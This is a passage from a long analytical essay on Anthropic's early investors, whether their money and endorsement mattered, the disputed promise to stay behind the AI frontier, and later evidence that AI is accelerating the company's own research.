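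Alexander did not conclude that people should turn against the labs. He argued that a campaign to shame AI companies would do most damage to those that could be shamed, which he took to be DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. If they slowed down, less careful companies would take the lead. Using made-up dates, he asked whether readers would prefer OpenAI to build superintelligence in 2040 or Facebook to build it in 2044, though he accepted that a delay of thirty years might change the answer. He also argued that such a campaign would deprive the safety movement of its access to the latest models and its good reputation among AI researchers, many of whom it hoped to recruit.

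These are arguments against open hostility, but they are much weaker as reasons to buy shares. Dai's refusal did not slow DeepMind or OpenAI or lose the movement any allies. Alexander's case also relied on the careful companies keeping a clear lead. By early 2023 he was less hopeful about that, according to passages collected by Scene Wiki. He wrote that no lab had established a commanding lead and that the labs' research had "just moved everyone forward together".

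### How many people warned in public

Yudkowsky's chat is the only known public statement from 2021 that clearly expresses doubt about Anthropic's direction. He seems to have assumed that Anthropic was already another scaling company, so even he did not warn that it would become one. Rob Wiblin had asked Olah that August whether Anthropic might speed up the development of dangerous models, but he was raising an objection as an interviewer. Other doubts may survive in tweets or in comments on unrelated posts, but later critics would probably have cited a prominent warning if there had been one. One of these critics recalled on the EA Forum that the safety community had responded to the new company "with broad support".

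Dai stayed silent because he thought it would be bad etiquette to publicly discuss views Amodei had expressed in a private document, and he could hardly have explained his refusal to invest without doing so. By 2023 he considered the document a historical curiosity, and people could learn about Anthropic's views on safety from other sources. He could have said earlier that he had declined to invest, without explaining why, but readers would have asked for the reason. By staying silent, he kept useful information from engineers who were deciding whether to work for the company.

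*What just happened?* says that alignment researchers were extremely afraid of criticising powerful people in public, and that their custom of assuming good faith gave Altman, and to a lesser extent Amodei, the benefit of the doubt for years. Its writer found very few public discussions, from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, of whether the AI companies deserved criticism. When he reread one of them, by Adam Shimi, he was "viscerally horrified" to discover that he had voted strongly against it, which he thinks he did because he was afraid of alienating OpenAI.

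That confession is good evidence of his own motives but weaker evidence of other people's. It also concerns OpenAI, where he later worked, but people showed similar trust in Anthropic. In February 2023, Joseph Miller posted *Dear Anthropic people, please don't release Claude*. One reply said that people at Anthropic were probably already thinking about such things, and questioned whether the post was needed.

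Yudkowsky had a different reason not to campaign. When a participant in his chat asked whether it would help to make the public afraid of AI research, he replied that this might gain three months, or perhaps two years, but would lose a great deal of goodwill. Governments might also respond by deciding to build general AI first. He did not think the extra time was worth much, since he saw no way to use it. So Yudkowsky, the best-known pessimist in either community, had little reason to organise opposition to Anthropic, even if he had thought worse of it than he did.

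Many people who said nothing about Anthropic probably had no objection to it. Yudkowsky's guests could have commented on it anonymously, but in the published transcript they seem to have mentioned it only once, to ask which of his conditions it failed.

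## Whether the communities' money and approval made a difference

Tallinn and Dai both worried about the founding of another AI lab, but Tallinn bought shares in Anthropic and Dai refused. Much of their disagreement is about whether the company would have grown in the same way without backers like them. An investor provides capital, which other investors can replace. He may also have an endorsement effect, influencing others by appearing to approve of the company. Tallinn's defence of his investment is mostly about capital and Dai's refusal was mostly about endorsement, so they could both be right.

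Tallinn argued in 2025 that Anthropic would have raised the same amount without him, perhaps on better terms. He allowed that investors who shared the founders' worries may have helped with recruiting. Under Dai's comment about his refusal, another LessWrong user gave four reasons to think that such investors had made a difference or compromised themselves:

1. Plenty of people want to invest in Anthropic now, but early money was much harder to replace.
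2. Most of the early staff joined because people in AI safety seemed to approve of the company, so that approval accounts for much of its value.
3. An investor who criticises the company is likely to lose his place in later rounds.
4. Owning shares gives him reasons, both financial and social, to take the company's side.

Tallinn and this commenter were both writing more than four years after the first investment, when everybody knew how valuable Anthropic had become.

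### Would other investors have paid?

The importance of the early money depends on whether somebody else would have invested in early 2021, and how long the founders would have had to look. The early money is a tiny part of what Anthropic has raised, but that doesn't answer the commenter, because Anthropic could hardly have raised billions before it had built anything. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts the total raised before the company listed its shares at $141 billion. The Series A was less than a thousandth of that, and the first two rounds together were about half of one per cent.

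Tallinn's evidence was that venture capitalists had funded several other companies started by people from OpenAI. The dates of those investments matter. Venture capital firms led every round in this table except Anthropic's.

| Company | Founder from OpenAI | Date of round | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariant (robotics) | Pieter Abbeel | May 2020 | $40 million |
| **Anthropic, Series A** | Dario Amodei and others | May 2021 | $124 million |
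| Adept | David Luan | April 2022 | $65 million |
| **Anthropic, Series B** | Dario Amodei and others | April 2022 | $580 million |
| Safe Superintelligence | Ilya Sutskever | September 2024 | $1 billion |
| Thinking Machines Lab | Mira Murati | July 2025 | $2 billion |

The two largest rounds came after ChatGPT had made investors eager to own part of an AI lab. They show that a famous researcher could raise a billion dollars with no product in 2024, but they are weak evidence about 2021. The two smaller companies are closer in time, and both raised much less than Anthropic did. Neither is a perfect comparison, because Covariant made software for warehouse robots and Adept's founders could not say they had led the work on GPT-3.

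Other evidence better supports Tallinn's view that the founders could have raised the money anyway. Inflection AI, which a co-founder of DeepMind helped start, raised $225 million in the spring of 2022 without a product, so investors were sometimes willing to invest that much before ChatGPT. Anthropic's Series A also included Schmidt, who had his own reasons to back Amodei. The critic whose long post Tallinn was answering agreed with him on this point, writing that the founders "could probably have raised a few hundred millions anyway". This concession is some evidence for Tallinn's view because it weakened the critic's own argument.

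On the other hand, not all ordinary investors wanted to invest. One angel investor (someone who puts his own money into young companies) later wrote that he turned Anthropic down because he doubted it could return 300 times his investment. He now thinks Amodei's record was reason enough to invest. He may have been considering a later, more expensive round than the first.

Anthropic named no conventional venture capital firms among the investors in its Series A and Series B announcements. The lists don't show whether the firms were not interested or the founders kept them out. Tallinn remembers the founders wanting to limit the influence of investors who would demand profits, which supports the second explanation.

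If the founders did turn such firms away, they could have raised as much without the donors, but the donors' money came with fewer demands. Venture capitalists might have pressed Anthropic to sell something sooner. The company trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and kept it private for months, just before ChatGPT came out, and a board answering to ordinary investors might have objected to the delay. So the donors may have slowed Anthropic down a little at first. This is a guess, and it would surprise both the donors' critics and Tallinn, who defends his investment by saying that it changed very little.

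The Series B money was probably harder to replace. Bankman-Fried's exchange alone supplied about $500 million, more than twice what Inflection raised that spring. Anthropic had about 40 employees and said it would use the round to build "large-scale experimental infrastructure". It is difficult to think of another investor who would have paid that exchange's $500 million for non-voting shares in April 2022.

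Google is the investor most likely to have replaced Bankman-Fried. It agreed to invest about $300 million in Anthropic in late 2022, which suggests that without Bankman-Fried the company might have waited less than a year for a similar sum. But by then Anthropic had already spent some of his money on computing power and staff, and Google might have offered less, or later, if it hadn't.

The commenter's claim about early money therefore seems to me about half right for the Series A and mostly right for the Series B. The Series A's $124 million was a lot to ask for, but probably not impossible to raise. Tallinn's claim covers only the start of the company. The money that was hardest to replace came from Sam Bankman-Fried, who had no part in the start.

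### What the first shares cost

The price of the first shares would help show how much other investors wanted them, but the available figures differ. Dai remembers a valuation of $1 billion, PitchBook estimates $461 million, and other secondary accounts give $550 million. The table shows what each figure would mean if it includes the $124 million of new money.

| Valuation | Share of the company sold for $124 million | Share bought with $10 million |
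|---|---|---|
| $461 million | 27% | 2.2% |
| $550 million | 23% | 1.8% |
| $1 billion | 12% | 1.0% |

The two lower figures may describe the same price. If PitchBook's figure excludes the money raised in the round, the company was worth $585 million afterwards, within about 6 per cent of the other estimate. The remaining difference could easily come from whether an analyst counts shares set aside for future employees. Neither adjustment brings the valuation close to $1 billion.

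Dai may have misremembered, or the vehicle he would have invested through may have paid a different price, perhaps at a later date. Only his figure, of the three, is first-hand, but he gave it four years later.

A price of $1 billion would support Tallinn's argument, because a company with no product and no published research could hardly have charged that much if investors were scarce. A price near $500 million is more ambiguous. The founders may have accepted it because nobody offered more, or they may have turned down better offers, giving up more of the company than they had to, so that they could choose their shareholders. Tallinn's remark about better terms fits the second possibility.

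Which valuation is right also affects how much the donors could later give away. In *Here’s who’s getting the richest from Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) put the company's value the day after it listed at about $1.1 trillion, which is 1,100 times Dai's figure and nearly 2,400 times PitchBook's. Later share issues diluted early investors' stakes, so none of them made that much on each dollar. But a donor who invested at PitchBook's valuation would still have more than twice as much to give as one who invested the same amount at Dai's.

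### Approval and hiring

The commenter claimed that people in AI safety approved of Anthropic, and that their approval brought in most of the early staff, who made the company valuable. On this view, more investment from safety people would have meant more approval and more growth.

Anthropic had about 40 employees in April 2022. At least 13 of the people who founded or soon joined it had worked at OpenAI, including the seven co-founders. They knew the Amodeis personally and had planned the new company with them or followed them from OpenAI, so an investor's name is unlikely to have persuaded many of them. If all 13 were still there, no more than about 27 employees came from elsewhere. For most of the staff to have joined because safety people approved, at least 21 of those 27 must have done so.

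That is possible, but the proportion is high. Some of them presumably came for the research, the salary or the chance to work with the people who had made GPT-3. Early employees have published few accounts of why they joined, and none seems to have named an investor as the reason. This is weak evidence that investors didn't influence them, because people don't usually explain a career move that way even when it's true.

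The commenter's claim is easier to defend if "safety people" includes the founders. Olah's and Amodei's reputations must have attracted researchers. But then the approval would have existed without any investors, so the claim has no bearing on whether Dai should have bought shares.

Others, such as 80,000 Hours and Larks, also endorsed Anthropic, with no money involved. The LessWrong user who had formed a good opinion of Anthropic from public information had several reasons for it, and the funders' names were only one. An engineer who read the same information would probably have formed much the same opinion if Tallinn had not invested, but might well have been suspicious if no well-known people in AI safety had supported the company.

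So the endorsement of the whole community was probably important, though most individual endorsements added little. Tallinn, a well-known donor and the first name on Anthropic's list, is a likely exception. Dai's name would not have been on the list, because the members of a small investment vehicle would have come under "and others". His approval could have spread only by word of mouth, but many people in the community shared houses and went to the same parties, so it could still have reached the people Anthropic wanted to hire.

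Whether extra hiring did harm depends on what the new staff would have done otherwise. An engineer who left a Google advertising team for Anthropic added to the number of people building large models, while one who would otherwise have joined OpenAI did not. A third might have given up independent safety research, leaving the rest of the field with one fewer researcher. Years later, a LessWrong commenter who had made spreadsheets of the field estimated that Anthropic employed more than half of the safety talent in effective altruism, weighted by the commenter's view of each person's ability. Another user doubted it. Even if the true figure is much lower, a company that attracts such a large share of a small field has probably benefited from the field's approval.

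### Criticism from shareholders

Moskovitz and Tallinn were both early investors, and both have criticised AI companies. Besides his statement on the day of the listing, Moskovitz had voiced similar worries in several social media posts, according to the New York Times article that Jacobine reproduced. Moskovitz wants a slowdown and Tallinn wants a halt to training, either of which would probably reduce the value of Anthropic's shares.

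The timing of Moskovitz's statement makes it weaker evidence than it seems. He gave it as Anthropic was going public, after which anyone could buy shares and the company could no longer punish a critic by leaving him out of a private round. He had also given his stake away more than a year earlier. Testing the commenter's prediction would require an investor who criticised Anthropic harshly in 2022 or 2023 and then tried to invest again. There seems to be no public example of that, which could mean that investors had few complaints or that they feared being shut out if they voiced them.

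The two men are also unusual shareholders because both were rich before Anthropic existed and could lose the whole investment without changing how they live. An engineer or a small investor with most of his savings in the company would find it much harder to support a law that halved those savings, so I would not take Moskovitz's frankness as a guide to how other shareholders behave.

Their shares gave the early investors little control to counter these pressures. Anthropic says in its share filing that its co-founders will together hold 50.1 per cent of the votes on most matters that go to shareholders. A worried shareholder can therefore influence the company mainly through what he is willing to say, and the commenter thought that owning the shares would make him say less.

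### A worked example

Suppose an investor puts $10 million into a new AI lab, and other people would have supplied 90 per cent of this if he had refused. The lab then has only $1 million more because of him. His shares eventually return $500 million, or 50 times his money, while an ordinary fund would have returned $20 million. If he gives everything to AI safety, investing in the lab lets him give $480 million more. All the numbers in this example are invented.

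Suppose that the lab's growth is harmful, and that offsetting each extra dollar of early capital takes $20 of later safety grants. The harm from his extra $1 million would take $20 million of grants to offset, and the investment pays for $480 million, which is an excellent trade. It would still be worth making if nobody else would have put in any of his money, since offsetting the harm would then take $200 million.

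The endorsement effect changes this because other investors' money doesn't replace it in the same way. If his name attracts engineers and other backers who help the lab as much as a given amount of extra early capital would, the investment does more harm than good once that amount exceeds the figure in the last column.

| Grants needed to offset $1 of early capital | Harm from the extra $1 million | Endorsement at which the investment becomes harmful |
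|---|---|---|
| $20 | $20 million | $23 million |
| $100 | $100 million | $3.8 million |
| $480 | $480 million | Any amount |

For the first row, the calculation is 480 ÷ 20 = 24, less the $1 million he supplied himself.

A small investor with a good reputation who puts in $100,000 on the same terms adds $10,000 to the lab's capital and gains $4.8 million to give away. If it takes $20 of grants to offset each dollar the lab gains, his investment becomes harmful once his name is worth more than $230,000 to the lab. It could easily be worth that much if it persuaded one good engineer to join. His stake is a hundredth of the size, but the value of his name does not fall in proportion. By the same reasoning, it could therefore have been right for Tallinn to invest and for Dai to refuse, although Tallinn's name was probably worth more as well.

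The example favors the investor by guaranteeing him a return that nobody could have counted on in 2021. If he instead had a one-in-ten chance of the same success, and otherwise the shares became worthless and the lab did no harm, he would gain an average of only $30 million to give away. In the first row, he should then refuse once his name is worth just $14 million.

It also wrongly treats the return and the harm as separate. The shares pay best if the lab grows enormously, which is also when speeding it up is likely to have mattered most. Someone who thinks that Anthropic's growth makes the world safer would reject the whole set-up, because they would count the extra capital and the endorsement as further benefits. Whether others would have replaced the money would then affect how much credit they can take.

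Some of the early profit never reached safety work. FTX's bankruptcy estate sold its stake, the largest early investment, in 2024, so Bankman-Fried's causes gained nothing from its later rise in value. All seven founders, however, have pledged 80 per cent of their shares to philanthropy. Quiroz-Gutierrez valued their combined holdings at roughly $142 billion, which would make the pledges worth about $114 billion. The pledges are not legally binding, and the money need not go to AI safety. The founders would presumably have made the same pledges with venture capitalists as shareholders, so the early donors can't claim much credit for them.

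### Records that would settle it

The valuation should be the easiest of these questions to answer. Anthropic is registered in Delaware, where companies normally list the original price of each series of preferred shares in their certificate of incorporation, which anyone can order from the state. The notes to a company's accounts often give the number of shares in each series. With both figures, adjusted for any later share splits, one could check PitchBook's estimate and whether Dai's vehicle paid a different price.

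Finding out whether the money was replaceable would require the founders' correspondence from early 2021, especially any written venture capital offers they turned down. One definite offer of $100 million would nearly prove Tallinn right about the Series A, while a list of refusals from investors would nearly prove him wrong. Correspondence from early 2022 would show whether anyone was competing with Bankman-Fried.

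The effect on hiring would be harder to establish. Anthropic may still have emails in which early candidates asked who the investors were, or explained why they had accepted or refused a job. Interviews with the first 40 employees would help less, because most are now very rich and have had five years to find justifications for joining.

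## Whether backers were told Anthropic would stay behind the frontier

Some of Anthropic's early supporters believed it would not push the frontier, and this belief may have helped it raise money and hire staff. The belief became controversial on 4 March 2024, when Anthropic released Claude 3 and described the largest version, Opus, as "leading the frontier of general intelligence". Several LessWrong users thought the company had broken a promise. They searched for evidence of the promise and found interviews, private conversations and many people who remembered hearing about it, but no document that contained it.

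### What the promise could have been

People used similar words for three different policies:

- Anthropic would not train the most capable models.
- Anthropic might train them, but would not release them until a competitor had released something as good.
- Anthropic would not speed up a race between AI developers.

A company that limits only its releases can still train the world's strongest model and keep it for research. It can also speed up a race without releasing the model, if competitors hear about it. So two people could both remember a promise to stay behind the frontier and disagree about whether Anthropic had kept it, depending on whether they thought it covered training or only releases.

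### What Moskovitz and Gwern understood

Moskovitz reportedly understood from talking to Dario Amodei that the company had made a "commitment to not meaningfully advance the frontier with a launch". A commenter quotes these words under *Anthropic AI made the right call*, a LessWrong post defending the release of Claude 3. Moskovitz's public statement has since disappeared, though the LessWrong user Raemon says he read it before then. The words "with a launch" suggest a limit on releases, not on training, and "meaningfully" allows small advances.

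Gwern, the pseudonymous writer who had helped track the departures from OpenAI, then described talking to Amodei at some length in late October 2022, about a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. He understood that Anthropic would invest heavily in scaling and build models at or beyond the frontier for safety research, but would "only release access to second-best models". It would wait for somebody else to raise the public standard before catching up, so that it could stay relevant without adding to the race.

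Gwern gave his account from memory nearly a year and a half later, after reading Moskovitz's, so his memory could have drifted towards what other people were saying. But he remembered a detailed policy and a reason for it, which he is less likely to have constructed from a vague remark. He also expected Anthropic to train frontier models, so his account contradicts the strictest reading of what backers were told.

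Amodei had argued for something similar at OpenAI. According to the journalist Karen Hao, he told colleagues in 2019 that OpenAI should scale its language model as fast as possible but not release it immediately. This makes it more likely that Gwern understood him correctly.

Moskovitz discussed AI safety in Stratechery's *An Interview with Asana Founder Dustin Moskovitz about AI, SaaS, and Safety*, recorded in October 2025, without mentioning a broken promise. He said he was a board observer at Anthropic and did not feel "super resolved" about whether building more capable models also meant building dangerous ones. He also imagined Anthropic gaining a lasting lead in coding if it "decided to keep the next generation for themselves", and noted that other labs were using its models to write code. By then he evidently did not think Anthropic was holding back its best models. The interview is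 weak evidence of what Amodei had told him earlier, because the interviewer did not ask and a board observer has good reason to be discreet.

### The first three Claude models

Anthropic's first two public models fit Gwern's account well.

| Model | Public release | Position at release |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 1 | March 2023 | Anthropic had kept an early version private since spring 2022 |
| Claude 2 | July 2023 | Weaker than GPT-4, though it could read longer texts |
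| Claude 3 Opus | March 2024 | Ahead of the original GPT-4, roughly level with newer versions |

Anthropic said in 2023 that it had begun to deploy Claude because the model was no longer so far from "the public state of the art". This implies that Claude had been ahead of publicly available models and that Anthropic waited for others to catch up. It is the best evidence that Anthropic followed a policy like the one Gwern described, because the company gave up a chance to release a chatbot before ChatGPT.

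People outside Anthropic noticed its restraint. Gwern pointed out that when Altman tried to remove Helen Toner from OpenAI's board in 2023, he used a paper she had co-written as the pretext. The paper mentioned in passing that Anthropic had not pushed the frontier as OpenAI had.

Claude 3 is harder to judge. In *The new Claude 3 model family from Anthropic*, a post on his software blog, Willison called it "a really big deal" that Claude 3 Opus consistently beat GPT-4 on the scores Anthropic reported. No other model had done this in the year since GPT-4 came out. But Anthropic's main comparison used the original GPT-4 from March 2023. A LessWrong user collected scores for later versions and found that one from November 2023 beat Opus on every test with scores for both. Anthropic acknowledged in a footnote that a newer GPT-4 had scored higher.

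The clearest advance was on GPQA, a set of science questions designed to be hard even with a search engine. Experts with doctorates in the relevant field get 65 to 75 per cent, and Opus got about 50 per cent on its first attempt. The user who had collected the scores initially wrote that Claude 3 did not substantially advance the frontier. After using Opus for a day, he found it noticeably better than GPT-4 at coding and mathematical reasoning, and decided that it advanced the frontier "at least a little". Another user tested 267 word puzzles, on which GPT-4 Turbo scored 31.0 and Opus 27.3. By the prices Willison lists, Opus cost two and a half times as much as GPT-4 Turbo per word of output.

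If Anthropic had promised never to release the best available model, Opus probably broke that promise, though narrowly. Its release could reasonably be seen as consistent with a weaker promise not to "meaningfully" advance the frontier. That defence would not last long, since Anthropic promised frequent updates at the launch and its public models were among the strongest in the world by 2026.

Anthropic's advertising made the defence harder. One commenter argued that the company had misled people whether or not Opus outperformed its rivals, because either the announcement was wrong or Anthropic had let people expect something else. Under *Anthropic AI made the right call*, another user wanted to discount the marketing because every company exaggerates. Someone replied that nobody could hold Anthropic to a commitment if its own public statements didn't count as evidence. This seems right,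 at least for a promise about competition, since a rival that reads that Anthropic has taken the lead may speed up whether or not the claim is true.

### Did Claude 3 speed up the race?

The post argued that Claude 3 might slow OpenAI down. If OpenAI had the only excellent model, investors would expect high profits and give it a lot of money. If several companies had similar products, investors would not know which would win, so they would divide their money and expect lower profits from each. In the post's example, OpenAI and Anthropic would each get a third as much as OpenAI would have received alone.

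In response, some critics doubted that Anthropic's fundraising had made it harder for OpenAI to raise money. Others thought competition could speed up a rival even if the rival had less to spend. One user, who planned to switch to Claude, imagined an email inside OpenAI telling staff to release their best models a bit faster before more customers left.

A LessWrong poll found that most respondents didn't think deploying Claude 3 had increased AI risk. One commenter cited this as approval of the launch, then corrected himself after another pointed out that a launch could be harmless and still break a promise. Many critics were angrier about the promise than about the model. On the EA Forum, one user concluded that filling a company with effective altruists made very little difference to its decisions. Another replied that Anthropic had to sell attractive products for other companies to copy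 its safety practices, and that modest gains a year after GPT-4 were not a major acceleration.

### A priority or a commitment

Raemon later asked several Anthropic employees at a party about Moskovitz's belief. As he remembers it, some of them said that staying off the frontier had never been an explicit commitment, though it might have been something the company was generally trying to do a couple of years earlier, part of its "de facto strategic priorities at the time". If he reports them accurately, these employees accepted much of what Gwern remembered but denied that it had bound the company.

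Evan Hubinger, who joined Anthropic in 2023, said he never had the impression that the company would refuse to advance the state of the art. Before joining, he had understood its strategy as thinking carefully about releases and advancing capabilities for the sake of safety research. He had talked regularly to its senior staff. He could remember only one person mentioning such a promise before Claude 3, and that person had heard it from someone outside the company. He blamed an honest miscommunication and a "game of telephone", in which a message changes as people pass it on. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, had asked more people and offered to bet against this explanation.

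In the same discussion, a commenter said that another Anthropic employee had confidently described the belief as widespread in 2022. The employee didn't want to be quoted, so the commenter sent Hubinger the exact words privately. Hubinger replied that the words referred to general thoughts about strategy. Because the message was private, readers can't check which interpretation is correct.

By September 2023 Anthropic had a written Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties the training and release of stronger models to safety measures, not to what competitors have released. Hubinger regarded this policy as the company's clarified strategy. Critics said that if it replaced an earlier intention to stay behind, Anthropic should have explained the change. The LessWrong user aysja, who has criticised the company several times, understood its initial strategy as staying behind other labs and wrote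 that, as far as aysja knew, nobody had explained what safety concern justified abandoning it. Elsewhere aysja called the change a "silent reneging on the commitment". The employees' accounts are consistent with a change of strategy, but they deny that there was a commitment.

One LessWrong user thought rationalists often mistake other people's plans for solemn vows. He suggested imagining that every plan begins with the speaker admitting he is making things up as he goes along. But he saw that this would have weakened the case for Anthropic. Its supporters would have had to tell people to work there or fund it because its leaders "sort of have a feeling right now" that they shouldn't push the frontier. He thought people would have behaved differently if they had heard that argument.

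### Samin's evidence

In November 2025 Mikhail Samin posted a long attack on Anthropic's honesty to LessWrong and the EA Forum. He wrote that its leaders had promised many people, including philanthropic investors and prospective employees, that they would not push the frontier. Some of them, he said, now felt Amodei had betrayed them. His most specific new claim was that Nishad Singh, the FTX executive who invested in the Series B, had formed the same impression as Moskovitz.

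Singh would be a useful third witness because he invested separately from Moskovitz, but Samin doesn't quote him or give a source for the claim. Samin also printed what looked like an Anthropic employee's statement from early 2023 that the company wanted to be near the front of the pack but not at the very front. The words were Raemon's summary of a conversation, and Samin removed them and apologised. In the same thread, another commenter remembered an employee saying that Anthropic meant to stay 18 or 24 months behind the frontier, but added that the employee later denied saying it.

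An Anthropic employee on the alignment team replied that several of Samin's claims came from people he knew to have lied about the company. He accepted some of the facts but strongly disagreed with how Samin had presented them. He said he had private information that supported a very different conclusion, but did not say whether it concerned the frontier. Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, advised readers to treat Samin's post as a collection of links and ignore most of its narrative, partly because he thought Samin had not considered how often the head of a lab has to change his mind.

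The most damaging comment came from someone who had once worked for MIRI and who thought Anthropic had probably been right to push the frontier, and so had little reason to invent a broken promise. The commenter still believed Anthropic's leaders had been "either dishonest or negligently-bad-at-self-modeling" about whether they would push it.

### Misunderstanding or deception

Raemon's 2025 comment listed six possible explanations. The table adds the evidence that would support each one.

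| Explanation | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Moskovitz and Gwern read too much into Amodei's words | Notes in which he clearly called it a current plan |
| Amodei explained himself badly | Mixed impressions among listeners, and attempts to correct them |
| He changed his mind | An internal policy from 2022 and a later decision to drop it |
| He was deliberately vague, to reassure an important backer | Messages about what impression to leave, or different accounts for different audiences |
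| He lied | Plans to release the best model, made while he was denying it |
| He deceived or confused himself | Sincere private statements alongside plans that contradicted them |

Raemon thought even an accidental misunderstanding would be serious, because Amodei was raising huge sums to build something dangerous. He also warned Anthropic's staff not to rely too heavily on the reassurance they had felt in meetings with Amodei, since Moskovitz had presumably felt reassured too.

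In a fundraising presentation that leaked in 2023, Anthropic told investors that whoever trained the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles". One commenter thought this was incompatible with a promise to avoid a meaningful lead, and concluded that Amodei must have lied to either the investors or Moskovitz.

Gwern saw no direct contradiction, because a lab could train models far ahead of everyone else's and release only something slightly worse than its main rival's product. New competitors would be afraid to spend billions catching up, since the leaders could respond by releasing what they had held back. The commenter doubted that investors would pay billions for a company that had promised to sell the second-best product. Gwern answered that OpenAI had raised tens of billions after telling investors to think of their money "in the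 spirit of a donation". His reading is possible, but someone asking for a billion dollars would be unlikely to explain the plan that way. Most investors would have taken the sentence to mean that Anthropic intended to win.

The simplest explanation is that Amodei described a real intention in 2022 and changed his mind after ChatGPT made the market far more competitive. Anthropic was holding Claude back when Gwern talked to Amodei, so he was probably not lying about the policy then. But a change of mind doesn't explain why nobody told Moskovitz and the others. One commenter distinguished between staff who spread a false belief, staff who knew about it and let it stand, and staff who hadn't noticed it. Anthropic's employees could hardly have been unaware of the belief after March 2024, when they were arguing about it on LessWrong. In November 2025 Samin was still asking the company to say whether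 its policy had changed.

### The missing evidence from 2021

These recollections all concern 2022 or later, or are undated. The earliest dated statement is Amodei's March 2022 interview with the Future of Life Institute, which Samin's post dates a year too late. In it, Amodei warned against racing ahead and said Anthropic should not "ramp up excitement or hype about giant models". He was giving an opinion about how to behave, nine months after the Series A. Singh invested in April 2022, and Gwern's conversation took place six months later.

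In 2021 Anthropic had no model to release, and its launch announcement set no limit on what it would build. Amodei could still have told investors privately that he planned to train large models and hold them back, as he had reportedly proposed at OpenAI. Such a promise would have been easier to believe then. In the comments on *Anthropic AI made the right call*, one user called it "really implausible" that any company with billions of dollars of investment would keep such a promise. Another replied that some investors and early collaborators had believed Anthropic would, because it was founded before ChatGPT, when commercial pressure seemed much weaker.

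But supporters' known arguments, including Tallinn's defence of his investment and Olah's answer to Wiblin in August 2021, don't depend on a promise to stay behind the frontier. Not every observer was reassured, either. In a long review of Claude 3, one writer recalled that his main thought on hearing of Anthropic's founding had been "oh no, another AI lab". He also remembered hearing many times that the company would not push the frontier, but could not find a source.

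Moskovitz is therefore the only Series A investor known to have believed in the policy. In 2024 a LessWrong user asked whether Moskovitz's conversation with Amodei took place before or after the Responsible Scaling Policy, and nobody seems to have answered. If they spoke before May 2021, he may have invested partly because of an assurance that Anthropic later abandoned. A later conversation cannot have influenced that investment, and Anthropic did not name him among the investors in its next round.

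## How the early hopes and warnings compare with what followed

The warning that Anthropic would be another scaling company was almost certain to prove right, because Anthropic announced in May 2021 that it would build large models. A better test is whether it became a commercial competitor at the frontier. Its launch statement left that open, and some backers later said they had understood that it would hold back from competing there.

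### A competitor at the frontier

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines the results of many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The best score has been rising by about 14 points a year. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* ranked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra first with 166 points and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 second with 164. At that rate, the gap is less than two months of progress, and Fable 5.1 was ahead on software engineering.

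Anthropic then took the overall lead with Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November 2026. Two days later, Epoch's newsletter gave the model a record 174 points, while GPT-6 Astra had 169 by then. OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly drawn level by 17 November. Anthropic is plainly at the frontier, but frontier models still have limits as replacements for staff. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried both models and four others on tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

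Anthropic is also a large business. Its revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, about 13.5 times the revenue of a year earlier (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*). It had 5,300 employees at the end of September, compared with about 35 in March 2022. Nearly half of its revenue comes through marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which also compete with it for users. The founders had left OpenAI partly over how much power Microsoft might have there, and Anthropic now reaches many of its customers through Microsoft and two companies of similar size.

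Anthropic went public mainly to raise more money for itself. Existing shareholders are selling only about 3 per cent of the 825 million shares on offer, according to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Mowshowitz puts the company's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion and expects it to need more. According to him, the core of its business plan is "closing the loop", or using AI to research better AI, and Anthropic tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do so. This plan is more ambitious than stacking more neural network layers, which Yudkowsky expected the company to do in 2021.

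Mowshowitz thinks the filing plays down the danger "quite a lot". But Nolan found a warning in it about "existential risks to society", and the 2021 launch announcement had no such warning. Anthropic also warns investors that employees who joined for its safety mission might leave if they decide the company isn't living up to it.

### Research that speeds itself up

Staff from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 to examine how far it had got with closing the loop. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power and headcount. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the underlying figures,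 which come from Anthropic's version of the Epoch index.

| METR's analysis | Speed compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main estimate, Anthropic's models | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other reasonable ways to analyse the scores | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. On the main estimate, Anthropic would therefore be improving its models at about 1.2 times the old pace without AI's help. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR's researchers were confident that growth in training compute did not explain the change, and saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. He also points out that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so it may not apply to messier work.

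Outsiders can't check most of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the researchers found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". That fits its 2023 policy of not publishing most capabilities research, and any company protecting a lead would also do the same.

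Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at which AI-assisted research doubles the pace of progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) traces the wording through successive versions of the share filing. Anthropic first told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, then said on 10 November that it had met it, based on the models it expected to build rather than those it had. METR suspected that the company had been slow to notice. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but said they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

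Anthropic did become another competitor at the frontier, as some people had feared. Their deeper fear was that it would make dangerous AI arrive sooner, and none of these figures measures that. METR compared Anthropic with its own past rather than with a world in which its founders had stayed at OpenAI.

### Safety research on large models

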